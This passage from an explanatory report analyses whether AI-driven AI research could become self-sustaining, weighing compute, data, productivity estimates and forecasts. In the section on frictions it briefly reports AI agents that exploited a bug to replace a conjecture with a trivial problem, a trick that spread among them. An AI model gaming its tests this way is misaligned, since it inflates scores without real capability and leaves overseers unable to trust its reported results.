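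Money could be the first limit, since OpenAI already projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Revenue that triples every year would keep up with investment that grows 2.5-fold a year, but frontier developers still depend heavily on outside investors. Exponential growth in spending would also soon be limited by the size of the economy. If an industry invested 1% of a country's output and increased that investment 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 39% in four years if output stayed the same. In Epoch AI's economic model GATE, AI investment can exceed a fifth of yearly output, but only because AI automates so much work that the investment pays for itself.

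**Data.** Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out of suitable human-written text within this decade. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. Developers can instead let a model spend a long time on a problem, keep only the good answers and train the next model on those. This works best where a program can check the answers, so a data shortage may slow progress in some fields long before others.

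### When would progress sustain itself?

AI systems that do AI research could partly offset all of these limits. Better models would find better algorithms, which would produce better models. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how much progress each round brings.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes the returns to research with a number r. If twice as much research eventually doubles the efficiency of software, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Doubling efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1.

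Today people still do much of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition:

r × e × c > 1

Here c is the capability gained from better algorithms, and e is the extra research effort gained from better capability. Self-sustaining acceleration here means progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and compute.

They estimate that r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point makes research about 15% more productive. A 1% improvement in algorithms then adds 0.065 points, which adds 1% to research effort, which improves algorithms by another 1%. (The arbitrary units of the ECI don't matter here, because they cancel out.)

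Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual gain per point could be much lower.

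At 9%, the first 1% improvement leads to another 0.59%, then 0.34% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. So a loop that can't sustain itself can still more than double the effect of outside inputs. If staff and compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The next table varies only the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, with research effort still assumed to triple every year.

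| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest efficiency estimate, which is 10-fold, Anthropic's reported fourfold gain would already be enough. But that estimate is recent, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again. The value of c is also uncertain. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a tenfold increase in effective compute seems to have added only about six ECI points. With that slope and threefold efficiency growth, the threshold would be nearly 40%.

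The gain per point averaged 9%, but it may also have been rising. If the first 10 of the 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised this to four times, the gain per point would have gone from 4% to about 18%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't have the data to trace how the gain changed, but they think the return has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

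Their paper contains a second way to estimate e, based on developers' spending. If a 2023 Epoch AI study still applies, each ECI point has the same effect as adding 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The resulting increase in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the increase to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half.

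Developers don't publish the share, though it is clearly growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but if that share started out tiny, it could still be far below half. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows OpenAI's AI spending for a typical researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

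### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much AI research its models do. Its index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the model does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

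IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate one rated the level of automation. Claude's ratings of Anthropic's automation aren't independent evidence, but a rise from under 1% to 26% is hard to explain by rating errors alone if the method stayed the same.

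The index doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

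In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration, so many people were surprised when METR found in November that development at the company was going roughly twice as fast. The Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of that acceleration.

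This is the best evidence so far that AI research by AI can partly replace growth in compute. But it relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A loop as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate could double the pace of progress and still depend on growing inputs.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is much closer to that threshold, since their 9% would have to rise by a factor of only 1.7. Much of the difference could come from estimates of how productive AI makes researchers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with Anthropic's fourfold gain. With METR's figures, the same calculation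 implies that the loop would have to be roughly 4 to 7 times stronger.

Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and that further progress will need exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. Rising costs suggest that ideas are getting harder to find, but progress could still accelerate if AI increases the amount of research faster than ideas get harder to find.

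Another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, has held up less well. He published it in September, before METR's report on Anthropic and before the best ECI score reached 173. He says that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models recently went from weak to extremely strong by persistently trying ideas people had overlooked.

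The comparison is reasonable for tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can check the result immediately. It is weaker for new training methods, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Testing this takes a large experiment, and thousands of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

### Why a self-improving system may still slow down

The easiest research may run out first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. Its early results would look spectacular, but the gains would soon fade. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its speed can at most double.

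A part of the process that AI can't improve would limit the overall gain. Suppose training requires two steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI cuts the compute for the first step by a factor of 100. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cutting the first step by another factor of 100 reduces the total by less than 1%.

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress beyond human-level AI, along with forces that might counter each one:

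| Friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Synthetic data, simulations and learning by trial and error |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Today's neural networks aren't enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Far more AI researchers |
| AI systems can't form new concepts from raw data | Groups of AI systems and learning from direct experience |
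| Nobody can test superhuman systems quickly and reliably | Automated tests |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

They think the fourth friction may be minor. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. This calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, and they would still have to wait for experiments.

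Using more AIs as researchers wouldn't remove the problem of testing. Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures found a bug that let them replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick quickly spread among the agents. A system that improves itself against a faulty test could keep raising its score without becoming more capable.

These frictions could turn fast growth into an S-curve, but they needn't produce a plateau. If progress depends on compute for experiments, it may slow to a pace set by that compute and continue as long as the compute grows. Progress would stop only if every remaining source of improvement ran out. Genewein and colleagues say it is too early to tell which frictions would slow progress and which would stop it.

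Growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that infinite growth by a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If successive rounds took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, at most 24 rounds would fit. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite.

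### Why the forecasts disagree

| Forecast | Assumption about inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute growth slows, and AI researchers can't replace it | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Compute, power and data can keep growing | Current trends can continue to 2030 |
| Naam | The research loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself | Rapid progress without an explosion soon |
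| Patel | AI soon does research as well as the best people | Superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027 |

The first and last rows differ most. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no self-sustaining loop, so their dates can't count as evidence against one. Patel's forecast depends on AI researchers getting much more out of each experiment or needing far fewer experiments. Neither Anthropic's automation index nor the number of tasks that AI completes can show whether that is happening.

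Many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. The blogger also warns against treating 2027 as the expected date, and says a coordinated slowdown would make all of these forecasts too early.

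Anthropic has considered whether its exponential curves are really S-curves, or whether energy and chips will run short. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and AI help and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, but acknowledge that they would be expensive.
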